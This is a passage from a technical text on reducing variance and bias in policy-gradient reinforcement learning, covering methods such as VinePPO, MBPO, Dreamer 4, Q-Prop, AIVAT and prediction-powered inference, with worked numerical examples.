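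These objections are weaker for fresh continuations. VinePPO can divide the text at any convenient place, does not require judging whether a step is correct, and has no learned scores to exploit, though a flawed checker would still cause problems. The remaining objection is that it needs a lot of sampling.

### Sampling cost against critic bias

Suppose a solution has m steps of equal length, and the policy generates K continuations from the start of each step. Later continuations are shorter, and together they are as long as K(m + 1)/2 complete solutions. With K = 9, that is about 50 solutions for ten steps and about 450 for 100 steps. Each 100-step solution is also ten times as long, so the total number of tokens grows roughly with the square of the solution's length.

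If the chance of success starts at 0.5 and each of ten steps settles an equal share of the result, the outcome minus the starting estimate has a variance of 0.25. The advantage estimates from nine continuations have an average variance of about 0.053, of which 0.028 is sampling noise and 0.025 is the variance of the true advantages. Using fifty times the tokens therefore cuts the variance only to about a fifth, while 50 independent solutions would cut it to a fiftieth. An exact critic would cut it to a tenth without any extra continuations.

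VinePPO saved time in practice, even though by this measure it should be a poor use of computation. This is partly because the policy doesn't train on the extra continuations, and inference software can generate many of them in parallel. VinePPO was also compared with PPO, whose critic adds bias that more sampling can't remove. For much longer reasoning, the computation needed for continuations could easily outweigh the benefit.

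A language model can continue a solution from any point by rereading the text so far. But an agent that has edited files, changed a database or sent an email can continue several times from the same point only if someone can restore its environment. Most standard reinforcement-learning environments can only restart from the beginning. A critic doesn't require restoring intermediate states, so it is most attractive for long tasks with external effects, where its errors are also hardest to check.

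More data may make the critic more accurate. In *ABC* (2026), Pan, Draye and Schölkopf trained an 8-billion-parameter critic on 8.2 million solutions that five models of different sizes had written for about 103,000 mathematics problems. They then used it to train policies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. At the start of training, using the critic's values as a baseline cut the variance of the gradient by about 30 per cent.

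Pan and colleagues also compared two ways of using the critic's estimated advantages. One put them directly into the policy gradient, so the policy learned about real outcomes only through the critic. The other used them to reduce noise in the real outcomes, which leaves the gradient unbiased. The direct method was ahead at first, which suggests the critic had learned something useful about individual tokens. Its progress then slowed, while the unbiased method kept improving and overtook it.

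Policies trained with the unbiased method did about as well after 100 updates as policies trained with a version of GRPO did after about 6,000. Each of the 100 updates used many more solutions, so the number of new solutions fell only by about half, from about 1.6 million to 0.8 million. The critic required another 8.2 million solutions, so it reduces the total mainly for developers who already have such data or can reuse the critic for several policies.

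## Rewards from simulated futures

Sampling fresh continuations, as VinePPO does, requires an environment that can restart from any point. A learned model of the environment removes that requirement. The model is a network trained on recorded experience to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action, so the learner can use it to simulate futures from any state.

Model-based reinforcement learning replaces the true objective J(θ) with a surrogate, Ĵ(θ), which is the policy's average return inside the learned model. The learner can average over thousands of simulated episodes without acting in the environment, so it can reduce the variance of its estimate of ∇Ĵ as far as its compute allows. The difference between ∇Ĵ and ∇J is a bias that more simulation does not reduce.

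*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) gives the bound J ≥ Ĵ − C, where J is a policy's true return, Ĵ is its return inside the model, and C depends on the model's error and on how far the policy has changed since the data were collected. If a new policy's return inside the model exceeds the old policy's true return by more than C, the new policy is certain to be better, but in practice C is often very large.

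### Sample updates, expected updates and average states

In *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Sutton and Barto distinguish two ways of using a model to update a value estimate. A sample update simulates one next state and moves V(s) towards r + γV(s′). An expected update computes the average of r + γV(s′) over all possible next states, weighted by the model's probabilities, so it has no sampling noise.

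Sample updates sometimes make better use of computation than expected updates. With 1,000 equally likely next states, one expected update takes about as much work as 1,000 sample updates. After t sample updates, roughly 1/√t of the original error remains, so 100 of them remove about 90 per cent of the error with a tenth of the work. Any error in the model's probabilities affects both kinds of update.

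An expected update seems to need the whole distribution of next states, which is hard to learn when states are complex. Wan, Abbas and colleagues (2019), in *Planning with Expectation Models*, show when the average next state is enough. Describe each state by a vector of features x(s), and suppose that the value function is a weighted sum of them, V(s) = w·x(s). Then

E[r + γ w·x(s′)] = E[r] + γ w·E[x(s′)],

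so a model that predicts only the average reward and the average features gives exactly the same update as the full distribution.

This fails when the value is not linear in the features, for the same reason that the reward of an expected outcome can differ from the expected reward. If the next position is equally likely to be −1 or +1 and a position's value is its square, the average value is 1. But the average position is 0, which has a value of 0. Adding the squared position as a feature solves the problem because it makes the value linear in the features.

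The model may still need to be nonlinear. In a two-state example from Wan and colleagues, learning from real data gave the value function a weight of 8.89, while planning with the best linear model gave 0.953.

*Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (2021) adds that in random environments the learner must store values of states, not of actions. Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms with equal chances. The left button gives a reward of 1 in the first room, the right button gives 1 in the second, and the other button in each room gives 0. A learner that stores state values assigns 1 to each room, and therefore 1 to the average of the two. A learner that stores action values assigns 0.5 to each button in the average room, so even if it picks the best button there, it values the original action at 0.5 instead of 1.

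### How a small error grows with the horizon

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in work on exploration, bounds the effect of a model's errors on a policy's return. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state its assumptions as follows. The environment and the model share their states, actions and discount factor, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. In every state and for every policy, the model's expected reward is within ε_R of the true one, and its next-state probabilities differ from the true ones by at most ε_T, adding up the absolute differences. The policy's returns in the environment and in the model then differ by at most

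ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. The effect of reward errors grows in proportion to this horizon, and the effect of transition errors grows with its square, because a wrong reward affects one step while a wrong transition can affect every reward that follows. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward errors are less serious than transition errors.

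At long horizons this bound is far too pessimistic, because it allows the model to misplace more than all of the probability. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the two state distributions still overlaps. At least a fraction (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ does after t steps, which leads to the bound

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

They use a two-state environment to prove that no smaller bound is possible. The agent starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and in the real environment it never leaves that state. In the model, it has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to a state that gives no reward. The table uses a chance of 1 per cent, so ε_T = 0.02, with no error in the rewards.

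| Discount factor | True return | Return in the model | Error | Original bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 (8%) | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 (50%) | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91 | 909 (91%) | 9,990 |

Errors of this size can change the learner's choice. Suppose the agent has a second option, which gives a reward of 0.6 at every step and which the model predicts perfectly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first option is worth 100 and the second 60, but in the model the first is worth only 50, so the learner picks the worse option. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first option is still worth more in the same model, at 9.2 against 6.

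The lemma describes the worst case. Real errors may partly cancel, and an error that lowers the return of every action in a state equally does not bias the gradient there. The lemma also assumes that the model is accurate in every state, but a model is usually reliable only where it has data. The 2022 survey gives a version that instead uses the average error over the states that the data-collecting policy visits, and adds a term for how far the new policy differs from that policy. The term for transition error still grows with the square of the effective horizon.

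### Short simulations that feed a critic

The most direct way to limit this growth is to simulate only a few steps and let a critic estimate the rest. Feinberg, Wan and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Based Value Expansion for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compute the critic's training target as

V̂_H(s₀) = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂_{H−1} + γᴴV̂(ŝ_H),

where the hats mark simulated rewards and states and learned values. This is an H-step return, but the simulated actions come from the current policy. The learner can therefore start from states that it recorded long ago, under older policies, without having to correct for the difference.

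If the environment is deterministic and the model is exact, the target's mean squared error is γ²ᴴ times the critic's mean squared error on the states H steps ahead. With H = 10, this factor is 0.12 at a discount factor γ of 0.9 but 0.82 at 0.99, so ten perfect steps remove little error from a single target when γ is close to 1. An inexact model adds a term proportional to the squared error of its predicted states.

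Even if the model is exact, the target uses the critic's estimate at a simulated state, where the critic may be much less accurate than at the recorded states it learned from. Feinberg and colleagues therefore also train the critic on the simulated states. For a state reached after t simulated steps, they build the target from the remaining H − t steps.

They added this method to DDPG and tested it on three simulated robots. It learned faster than DDPG alone, and faster than a version of DDPG that only added simulated transitions to its training data. They used 10 simulated steps for the cheetah and swimmer. The model of the walker was too poor for that, so they used three, and the gain was smaller.

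On the cheetah task they also replaced the learned model with the true simulator, which removes model error. More simulated steps then helped, but each increase helped less than the one before. Without the extra training on simulated states, longer simulations eventually made learning worse, even with a perfect model.

### Weighting horizons by uncertainty

Choosing H separately for each task is awkward, and the best value may change as the model and the critic improve. Buckman, Hafner and colleagues (2018) propose STEVE, which combines all the horizons from 0 to H, in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion*. STEVE trains four transition models, four reward models and four critics, giving 64 estimates of the target at each horizon. It averages the estimates at each horizon, then combines these averages using weights proportional to the inverse of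 the estimates' variance. If the variances at three horizons are 4, 1 and 4, the weights are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

Buckman and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate the bias of the combined target, so their weights depend only on variance. An estimate therefore gets a large weight when all the networks produce similar values for it, even if those values share an error.

The simplest test of STEVE was a chain of 101 states, with a reward of −1 for each move and 100 for the last. With a perfect model, STEVE and fixed-horizon value expansion both needed a fifth as many samples as ordinary temporal-difference learning. When the model instead jumped to a random state 10 per cent of the time, fixed-horizon expansion diverged, while STEVE still converged to the right values, about twice as fast as learning without a model.

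On continuous-control benchmarks, STEVE matched or beat DDPG and fixed-horizon expansion on every task. On the hardest tasks, including a simulated humanoid, it was the only method to learn much within five million frames. Versions that weighted all horizons equally or with a fixed λ learned quickly at first, but plain DDPG later overtook them. Buckman and colleagues ran each of these variants only twice.

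It is less clear how much of the humanoid result came from simulation. On that task, STEVE soon gave almost no weight to simulated steps, which left a target averaged over four critics. Raising the maximum horizon still improved learning, so the model probably contributed something.

### Short branches from real states

Value expansion uses simulated steps to improve the critic's targets. Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), the method of Janner and colleagues, uses them as additional experience. It repeats four steps:

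1. Act in the environment and store the results.
2. Fit an ensemble of networks that predict a normal distribution over the next state and reward.
3. Pick stored real states at random and simulate k steps from each with the current policy, drawing each prediction from a randomly chosen network.
4. Train the policy and critic on the simulated steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous control.

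Because each simulation branches off from a real state, the learner gets experience from all stages of a long task without simulating the whole task. But the branches start from states that older policies reached, which causes an error separate from model error. Longer branches reduce this error but add more model error.

Janner and colleagues derive a bound that contains both errors, and it reduces to a simple rule. Let ε_m be the model's one-step error under the new policy and ε_π the change in the policy since it collected the data, both measured as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. After k simulated steps, one more improves the bound only if

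ε_m < γᵏ ε_π.

With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best branch length is 69 steps if the model's error is 0.05, 11 steps if it is 0.09, and zero if it is 0.1 or more. The rule depends on how well the model predicts the results of a policy it was not trained on. An earlier version of the bound used a worst-case estimate of this error and was always best at k = 0, so a learner that followed it would never use its model. Janner and colleagues then measured the error as policies changed, and found that it grew more slowly when the model had more training data.

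In experiments on MuJoCo robots, MBPO learned as much on the four-legged Ant task in 300,000 real steps as SAC did in 3 million. Most of the gain came from the model, since SAC learned only slightly faster when it made as many updates per real step as MBPO without simulated data. On the one-legged Hopper, branches that grew from 1 to 15 steps worked best, but single-step branches kept much of the benefit. Branches of 200 steps did worse, even though the model was still reasonably accurate over that length, and 500-step branches were too inaccurate for effective learning.

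The trained Hopper policy's returns in the model and in the real environment were also highly correlated, and across tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. Short branches thus gave the policy little chance to exploit the model's errors.

MBPO needs less real experience but more computation. According to *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020), it needs 2.5 to 5 times as many policy updates as SAC, and it also has to run the simulations. Later work has kept the basic design and refined the choice of branches. For example, *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) estimates where the model is reliable and adapts the simulations accordingly.

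### What a perfect model would add

If model error were the main obstacle, better models should bring large gains. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues tested this in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024) by running value expansion with the environment's own simulator as the model. They tested it on five continuous-control tasks, with nine random seeds each, and on four simple video games.

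In critic training, horizons beyond about five steps rarely helped on the control tasks, and the perfect model was only slightly better than a learned one. Even the perfect model improved the best performance by at most about 20 per cent. Retrace, which uses no model, did about as well as value expansion with a learned model and required almost no extra computation. It builds multi-step targets from stored real sequences and reduces the weight of actions that the current policy is less likely to take.

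These results apply to critic targets, not to methods like MBPO, which treat simulated steps as real. A perfect model would give such a method unlimited experience without further interaction with the environment, so model accuracy still limits what it can learn.

### Training wholly in imagination

The Dreamer agents train the policy only on simulated experience. They compress each observation into a compact representation, learn a world model that predicts the next representation from the current one and the action, and train an actor and a critic on the predicted sequences. Earlier versions kept collecting real experience during training, so new data could correct the world model where the policy had started to exploit its errors.

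Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, had no such corrections. It learned the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and did not act in the game until its final evaluation. In the first of three training phases, a video model with 2 billion parameters learned to predict the game's frames from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. In the second, it also learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular item. In the third, the policy improved by reinforcement learning on sequences that the model generated, starting from recorded situations.

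Several design choices limit the bias. Half of the training data showed players completing one of the tasks. Hafner and colleagues left this half out when training the world model in the second phase, because it would have made the predictions too optimistic. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the one that imitates the players, and so close to situations the world model was trained on. The discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play. Finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, but a fixed sequence of prompts divides the task into shorter ones, so the learner never has to simulate all of it.

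The policy update uses only the sign of each advantage, which gives tasks with different reward scales equal weight. This changes the average update, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation also does. If an action's advantage is +1 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise, its average advantage is negative, but most of its updates reinforce it.

Hafner and colleagues evaluated the agents over 1,000 hour-long games. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of them, an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. No agent had previously obtained diamonds from recorded data alone. An agent that started from the pretrained vision-language model Gemma 3 and imitated the players made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of games. Dreamer 4's own policy before the last phase is the fairest baseline for judging simulated training, because it uses the same world model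 and data. Reinforcement learning in imagination improved on that policy at every reported milestone, with larger gains for the harder items.

A person playing inside the world model completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model of Minecraft. But its context covered only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed without cause.

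*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey since extended to cover Dreamer 4, attributes the success of purely simulated training to a more expressive model and a larger, more varied dataset. Such a model generates experience more slowly, however, and smaller models still need real data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes MBPO-style training, which often uses 5 to 20 simulated steps for each real one but still needs the real steps to check the model's bias. So in 2026 learned world models can replace real experience in some settings with abundant recordings, while short simulated branches mixed with real data remain the practical choice elsewhere. Dreamer 4's success rate on diamonds also shows how difficult long tasks still are.

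### Gradients through the model

A score-based update needs only the simulated return. If the model is differentiable, the learner can also apply the chain rule through the simulated steps to calculate how a small change in an action would change the return. The resulting gradient estimate often has much lower variance, because each simulation gives a direction of improvement as well as a return.

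*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) explains when the gradient through a model goes wrong. In its simplest example, the policy's action is θ plus normally distributed noise w, and the reward is 1 if the action is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. With a standard deviation of 1 and θ = 0, the true gradient of the average reward is 0.40, because raising θ moves more of the actions above 0. The reward is flat on both sides of 0, however, so its derivative is 0 at every sampled action, and the gradient through the model is always 0, with no variance. The score-based estimate, with a baseline of 0.5, is |w|/2, which averages 0.40 and has a variance of 0.09.

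Simulators often replace such a step with a steep ramp, which makes the gradient through the model unbiased but hardly more useful. If the ramp is 0.01 wide, its slope is 100, and about one action in 250 lands on it. The variance of this gradient estimate is about 40, more than 400 times that of the score-based estimate. In about two thirds of batches of 100 actions, none lands on the ramp, so the estimated gradient and its measured variance are both 0. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. A learner that uses measured variance to decide how much weight to give the estimate will give it the most weight in these batches, where it is wrong.

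Physical contact produces steps and ramps of this kind, for example when a ball just clears a wall or an object starts to slip. In a chaotic system, variance can grow even without such a jump, because small changes multiply from step to step. If each step enlarges a change by 10 per cent, 100 steps enlarge it almost 14,000 times. The variance of the score-based estimate also tends to grow with the number of steps, but it does not depend on the size of these derivatives.

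Suh and colleagues' experiments fit this account. Gradients through the simulator worked better when one block pushed another through a soft spring, but score-based gradients worked better when the spring was 100 times as stiff. In a tennis-like game, the policy trained with gradients through the simulator missed many balls, while the policy trained with score-based gradients learned to return them.

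Whether bias or variance matters more depends on the task. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* and confirmed the bias in tasks built around discontinuities. But on the standard Ant and Hopper robots, variance was the main obstacle, even after they made the contacts 10 and 50 times as stiff. A mixture of the two gradients, weighted at each step by their measured variances, did best on these robots. A method designed to detect the bias did no better there than ordinary variance weighting.

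Onoda and colleagues stress that "unbiased" here refers to the objective inside the simulator. A learned model also has its own errors, and its derivatives can be wrong even where its predictions are close. If a network replaces the abrupt change at a collision with a gradual one, its gradients may be smooth and consistent but point the wrong way in the real environment.

Long chains of derivatives can cause problems even when the model is accurate. When Palenicek and colleagues trained policies with gradients through the true simulator, long horizons reduced performance, and some runs ended early because the gradients exploded. Dreamer 4 avoids these chains by using the log-probabilities of sampled actions in its policy update, which therefore doesn't differentiate through the predicted frames.

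## Correcting a model's expectation with the sampled outcome

A learner that has both a reward model and real outcomes can compute the gradient from the model, then add a correction based on how far the actual reward differed from the model's prediction. On average, the correction removes all of the model's bias, but it usually brings back the noise that the model was meant to remove.

### The corrected estimator

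Suppose the learner can calculate the modelled reward R̂(s,a) for every action. The gradient of the model's expected reward is then a sum over actions, which needs no sampled action. The learner also takes one action a, receives the reward r, and multiplies the score by the model's error on that play:

ĝ = Σₐ′ ∇π(a′|s) R̂(s,a′) + (r − R̂(s,a)) ∇log π(a|s).

The average of R̂(s,a) ∇log π(a|s) over the policy's actions equals the sum in the first term, so the two cancel. This leaves the average of r ∇log π(a|s), which is the true gradient. The argument holds even if R̂ is inaccurate. If R̂ is the same for every action, the first term is zero and R̂ is an ordinary baseline. Otherwise, R̂ is a control variate that depends on the action, as in Pankov's estimator.

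The argument requires R̂ to be independent of the reward it corrects. As with a critic, a model fitted to the same batch of plays may reproduce every reward exactly, in which case the corrections are zero and the bias remains.

### Which model has to be right

Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, relate this estimator to doubly robust evaluation, which Dudík and colleagues introduced to the field in 2011 for one-step problems. Jiang and Li later extended it to problems with many steps. The aim there is to estimate the value of a policy π from plays that another policy, μ, made. With μ̂ as the analyst's estimate of μ, each recorded play gives the estimate

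Σₐ′ π(a′) R̂(a′) + (π(a)/μ̂(a)) (r − R̂(a)).

Its average differs from the true value by

Σₐ π(a) (μ(a)/μ̂(a) − 1) (Q(a) − R̂(a)).

Every term in the estimate's bias is the product of an error in the action probabilities and an error in the rewards. The estimate is therefore unbiased if either the action probabilities or the rewards are modeled correctly, which is why it is called doubly robust.

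In the two-option problem, a policy that picks each option half the time is worth 0.55. Suppose the reward model estimates 0.55 for A and 0.58 for B, and the records come from an old policy that chose A 80 per cent of the time. The model's estimates alone give a value of 0.565. Correcting them with the sampled outcomes and the old policy's true probabilities gives an average of exactly 0.55. If the analyst wrongly assumes that the old policy chose each option half the time, the corrected average is 0.589, which is further from 0.55 than the uncorrected value.

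A policy-gradient learner that samples actions from its own policy has access to their probabilities, so its gradient is unbiased whatever the reward model predicts. An accurate reward model can help only by reducing the variance.

### The noise comes back

With estimates of 0.55 for A and 0.58 for B, the model's own gradient at even odds is −0.0075, which points towards B, the worse option. The correction has four possible values.

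| Option | Reward | Probability | Correction | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.30 | +0.225 | +0.2175 |
| A | 0 | 0.20 | −0.275 | −0.2825 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | −0.210 | −0.2175 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | +0.290 | +0.2825 |

The corrections average +0.0325, which brings the average estimate to 0.025, the true gradient. But the corrected estimates have a variance of 0.0613, no better than the 0.06125 of ordinary sampling with a baseline, so the learner still needs about 98 plays.

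For a given state, the law of total variance gives

Var(ĝ) = E[ Var(r|s,a) × ‖∇log π(a|s)‖² ] + Var( (Q(s,a) − R̂(s,a)) ∇log π(a|s) ).

The first term, the outcome noise, does not contain R̂ because subtracting a fixed prediction from a random reward leaves its variance unchanged. In the example, the outcome noise is 0.06125, and the term for the model's errors, which is all that even a perfect model could remove, is only 0.00006.

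The same is true when the policy favours one option. At p = 0.9, a perfect model with the correction reduces the number of plays needed only from 284 to 277, while the same model without the correction reduces it to about seven. Correcting for a possibly wrong model therefore removes nearly all the benefit of a right one, at least when the outcome noise is large and the correction uses one realised outcome per play.

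### Q-Prop and the source of its gains

When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the sum over actions becomes an integral that is usually hard to calculate. *Q-Prop* (Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2016) replaces the critic with a linear approximation around the policy's average action. The average of a linear function depends only on the average action, so the learner can calculate the critic's part of the gradient exactly. The critic can learn from old data because its errors do not bias the gradient estimate.

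Gu and colleagues also multiply the approximation by a weight, η, in both terms. Any η fixed in advance leaves the mean unchanged. With the best η, the variance of the number multiplying the score falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between the approximation and the sampled advantage. The critic can therefore reduce this variance whenever it is correlated with the advantage, even negatively.

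"Q-Prop: Sample-Efficient Policy Gradient with an Off-Policy Critic" compares Q-Prop with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO. On a simulated humanoid, Q-Prop passed a score of 2,500 after 14,750 episodes, while TRPO's best score in 30,000 episodes was 918. Q-Prop reached its target score on the Walker robot in about a fifth as many episodes as TRPO, but was slightly slower on Hopper.

Tucker and colleagues doubted that lower variance explained such gains. They split the variance into parts from the states visited, the action chosen and the events that follow, and measured each part on simulated robots. An action-dependent correction can affect only the part from the action. With full returns, the part from later events was so much larger that even a perfect correction would have made little difference. With GAE, which reduces the noise from later events, a perfect correction would have helped, but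 a learned one did no better than a learned baseline.

The explanation lay in the code. Q-Prop's implementation divided the correction by its standard deviation in the batch, σ̂, but did not divide the model's part. If M is the model's gradient, the average update is roughly

(∇J − M)/σ̂ + M,

which equals the true gradient only when σ̂ = 1. If σ̂ is 100, the correction has 1 per cent of its proper weight, and the learner mostly follows its critic. When Tucker and colleagues divided both parts by σ̂, Q-Prop did about as well as TRPO on the two robots they tested. The original code beat both. The improvement was real, then, but it came from accepting the critic's bias.

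Tucker and colleagues found a different problem in a method based on Stein's identity, whose original paper reported variance reductions of up to six orders of magnitude. The value function was so poorly fitted that adding an ordinary baseline achieved a similar reduction. They got a more reliable improvement by making the value function depend on the time left in the episode. They still expect action-dependent corrections to help where a single action, such as stepping off a cliff, can decide the outcome.

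### Subtracting luck when the odds are known

A correction can remove outcome noise if the learner observes the random event that caused it and has the correct probabilities for that event. Suppose a roll of a fair ten-sided die decides each play, and option A wins on 1 to 6 while option B wins on 1 to 5. The learner observes the roll but wrongly predicts that both options win on 1 to 5. It subtracts the reward it predicts for that roll, 1 or 0, from the actual reward and adds back the average prediction over all rolls, 0.5.

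The corrected reward for B is now always 0.5. For A it is 0.5 on nine rolls out of ten and 1.5 when the die shows 6, which still averages 0.6. The mistaken belief adds no bias because the die is known to be fair, so the subtracted quantity has a known average. The variance of the gradient estimate falls from 0.06125 to 0.01125, and the learner needs 18 plays instead of 98.

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) apply this idea to poker in *AIVAT*. They describe an 80,000-hand match in which the program Claudico lost to four professionals by a margin that professionals consider huge, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. For each deal, their method, AIVAT, subtracts the estimated value of the resulting position from the outcome and adds back the average estimate over all the cards that could have come. If the analyst knows one player's strategy, AIVAT treats that player's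 random choices in the same way, and also averages over the private cards the player might have held.

In a million simulated hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the standard deviation per hand was 25.96 chips. Correcting for the cards alone reduced it to 21.29. AIVAT reduced it by 68 per cent, to 8.10, so about a tenth as many hands give the same precision. The value estimates came from a very simplified version of the game. In Leduc hold'em, a much smaller game with nearly exact value estimates, the standard deviation fell by more than 99 per cent.

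The guarantee again depends on choosing the value function independently of the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) fitted the value function to 10,000 recorded hands involving the poker program Pluribus, minimising the variance on those same hands. All 14 players then appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. By fitting the value function to a statistical test instead, they could make the test support either a win or a loss for the same player. Kim and Sandholm also propose giving less weight to estimates for which the value function is uncertain. This reduced the number of hands needed by up to 43.0 per cent, but it can introduce bias.

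All these studies use AIVAT to evaluate players, not to train them. A learner could subtract the luck of the cards in the same way. It could not simply subtract the luck of its own current action, because it learns from the difference between good and bad choices. If it subtracted that luck, it would have to add back the exact gradient of the subtracted part.

### ABC: later tokens as luck with known odds

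RLVR suits this approach well, because all the luck after a token comes from the language model's own sampling, whose probabilities the training program can read. Pan and colleagues use this in their unbiased estimator, ABC, short for advantage-based control variates. For the first token of an answer with final reward G, it is

ĝ = (G − V̂(s₀) − Σₜ Â(sₜ,aₜ)) ∇log π(a₀|s₀) + Σₐ Â(s₀,a) ∇π(a|s₀),

and later tokens have the same formula, starting from their own state. The estimated advantages Â must average zero over the policy's choices in every state, which is easy to ensure by subtracting their mean.

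A later token's advantage then averages to zero whatever the first token was, so subtracting it adds no bias. The first token's own advantage does carry signal, and the last term restores it exactly.

If V̂ and Â are exact and all the randomness comes from the player's own choices, the bracket is zero for every answer, so the noisy part of the estimator is zero too. In the three-move game, for example, the starting estimate of 0.5 plus later changes totalling 0.5 equals the outcome of 1. Pan and colleagues prove that if the predictions of G are within ε for every answer, the extra variance is at most ε² times the mean squared length of the score. They therefore train the critic to minimise the squared difference between G and V̂(s₀) + Σₜ Â(sₜ,aₜ). The variance bound covers one token's contribution, not the sum over a whole answer.

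They measured the variance of the first update on 4,096 answers. The advantages reduced this variance more than the value baseline alone did for the policies with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, but not for the one with 1.7 billion, probably because the critic was badly wrong about a few states. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over 32 attempts per problem, after training with ABC, plain REINFORCE, or GRPO without division by the standard deviation.

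| Policy size and test | REINFORCE | GRPO variant | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, MATH500 | 29.5 | 47.4 | 53.2 |
| 1.7 billion, MATH500 | 62.3 | 67.1 | 68.8 |
| 4 billion, MATH500 | 75.5 | 80.3 | 78.5 |
| 0.6 billion, AIME 2025 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 1.7 billion, AIME 2025 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 billion, AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 10.6 | 13.1 |

ABC did about as well as the GRPO variant and clearly beat REINFORCE, which had no baseline. Pan and colleagues did not train a policy with only the value baseline, so it is unclear how much the advantages contributed to the final accuracy. The advantages may also contribute less as training progresses. As the 4-billion-parameter policy became more deterministic, its choices explained less of the variation in outcomes, and by the end the advantages hardly improved the critic's predictions.

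ABC would not help in the two-option problem, where the luck comes from the environment. It also would not help with the part of a language agent's results that depends on a flaky website or another person's reply.

### Many predictions and few outcomes

Sometimes real outcomes are scarce because they need expert judgement or laboratory work, while a model can score any number of cases cheaply. Statisticians have developed the corrected estimator for this situation under the name prediction-powered inference. With N predictions f(x) and n cases that also have a true outcome y, the estimate of the average outcome is

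(average of f over the N cases) + (average of y − f over the n cases).

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives confidence intervals that are valid without any assumptions about the model. The guide *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the predictions must not depend on the data used for the estimate.

A policy gradient is also an average, so the same formula applies to it. The learner averages R̂ times the score over many sampled answers, averages (r − R̂) times the score over the few with real rewards, and adds the two results.

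Suppose human ratings have a variance of 0.25, of which a model's scores explain 0.20. The average of 200 ratings has a variance of 0.25/200 = 0.00125. If the model also scores 10,000 other answers, the variance of the combined estimate is 0.20/10,000 + 0.05/200 = 0.00027. Matching that precision with human ratings alone would take about 930 ratings.

The method saves so many true outcomes here because the model predicts individual ratings well. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the share of true outcomes saved is roughly R², the proportion of their variance that the predictions explain, which is 80 per cent in this example. In the two-option problem, even a perfect model explains only 0.0025 of the total variance of 0.2475, so it would save about 1 per cent of the plays. Averaging the model's predictions over more actions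 removes the noise from sampling actions and prompts, but the n corrections still contain the outcome noise.

A poor model can make the estimate noisier than one from the true outcomes alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying the predictions in both averages by a weight λ, chosen from the data. Setting λ = 0 removes the model's predictions from the estimate, and λ = 1 gives the original method. Like η in Q-Prop, λ changes the estimator's variance but not the quantity it estimates.

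### Accepting some of the bias

If full correction brings back too much noise, the learner can correct only part of the bias. *Interpolated Policy Gradient* (2017), a successor to Q-Prop, deliberately mixes the sampled gradient with the critic's. Benslimane, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback*, use a simple version of such a mixture:

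ĝ = α ĝ_score + (1 − α) ĝ_model.

The learner uses only sampled outcomes when α = 1 and only the model's expectation when α = 0. The model's bias is scaled by 1 − α, and the variance of the sampled gradient is scaled by α².

The α that minimises the mean squared error of each update can move the policy in the wrong direction on average. In the two-option problem with the model that prefers B, the mixture averages −0.0075 + 0.0325α, so it points the right way only if α is above 0.23. The error-minimising α depends on the number of plays per update. With 58 plays it is about 0.5, which is high enough. With ten plays it is 0.15, and the policy moves towards the worse option on average. The error-minimising α is too low whenever there are fewer than 18 plays.

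Benslimane and colleagues study problems such as choosing a route when the system receives only the total travel time, not the time on each road. A separate model learns the average cost of each road from these totals. Because these averages do not depend on the policy, the model can keep improving while the policy changes, and its bias shrinks. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true costs and that the policy tries sufficiently varied routes. In the experiments, α fell as the model received more data.

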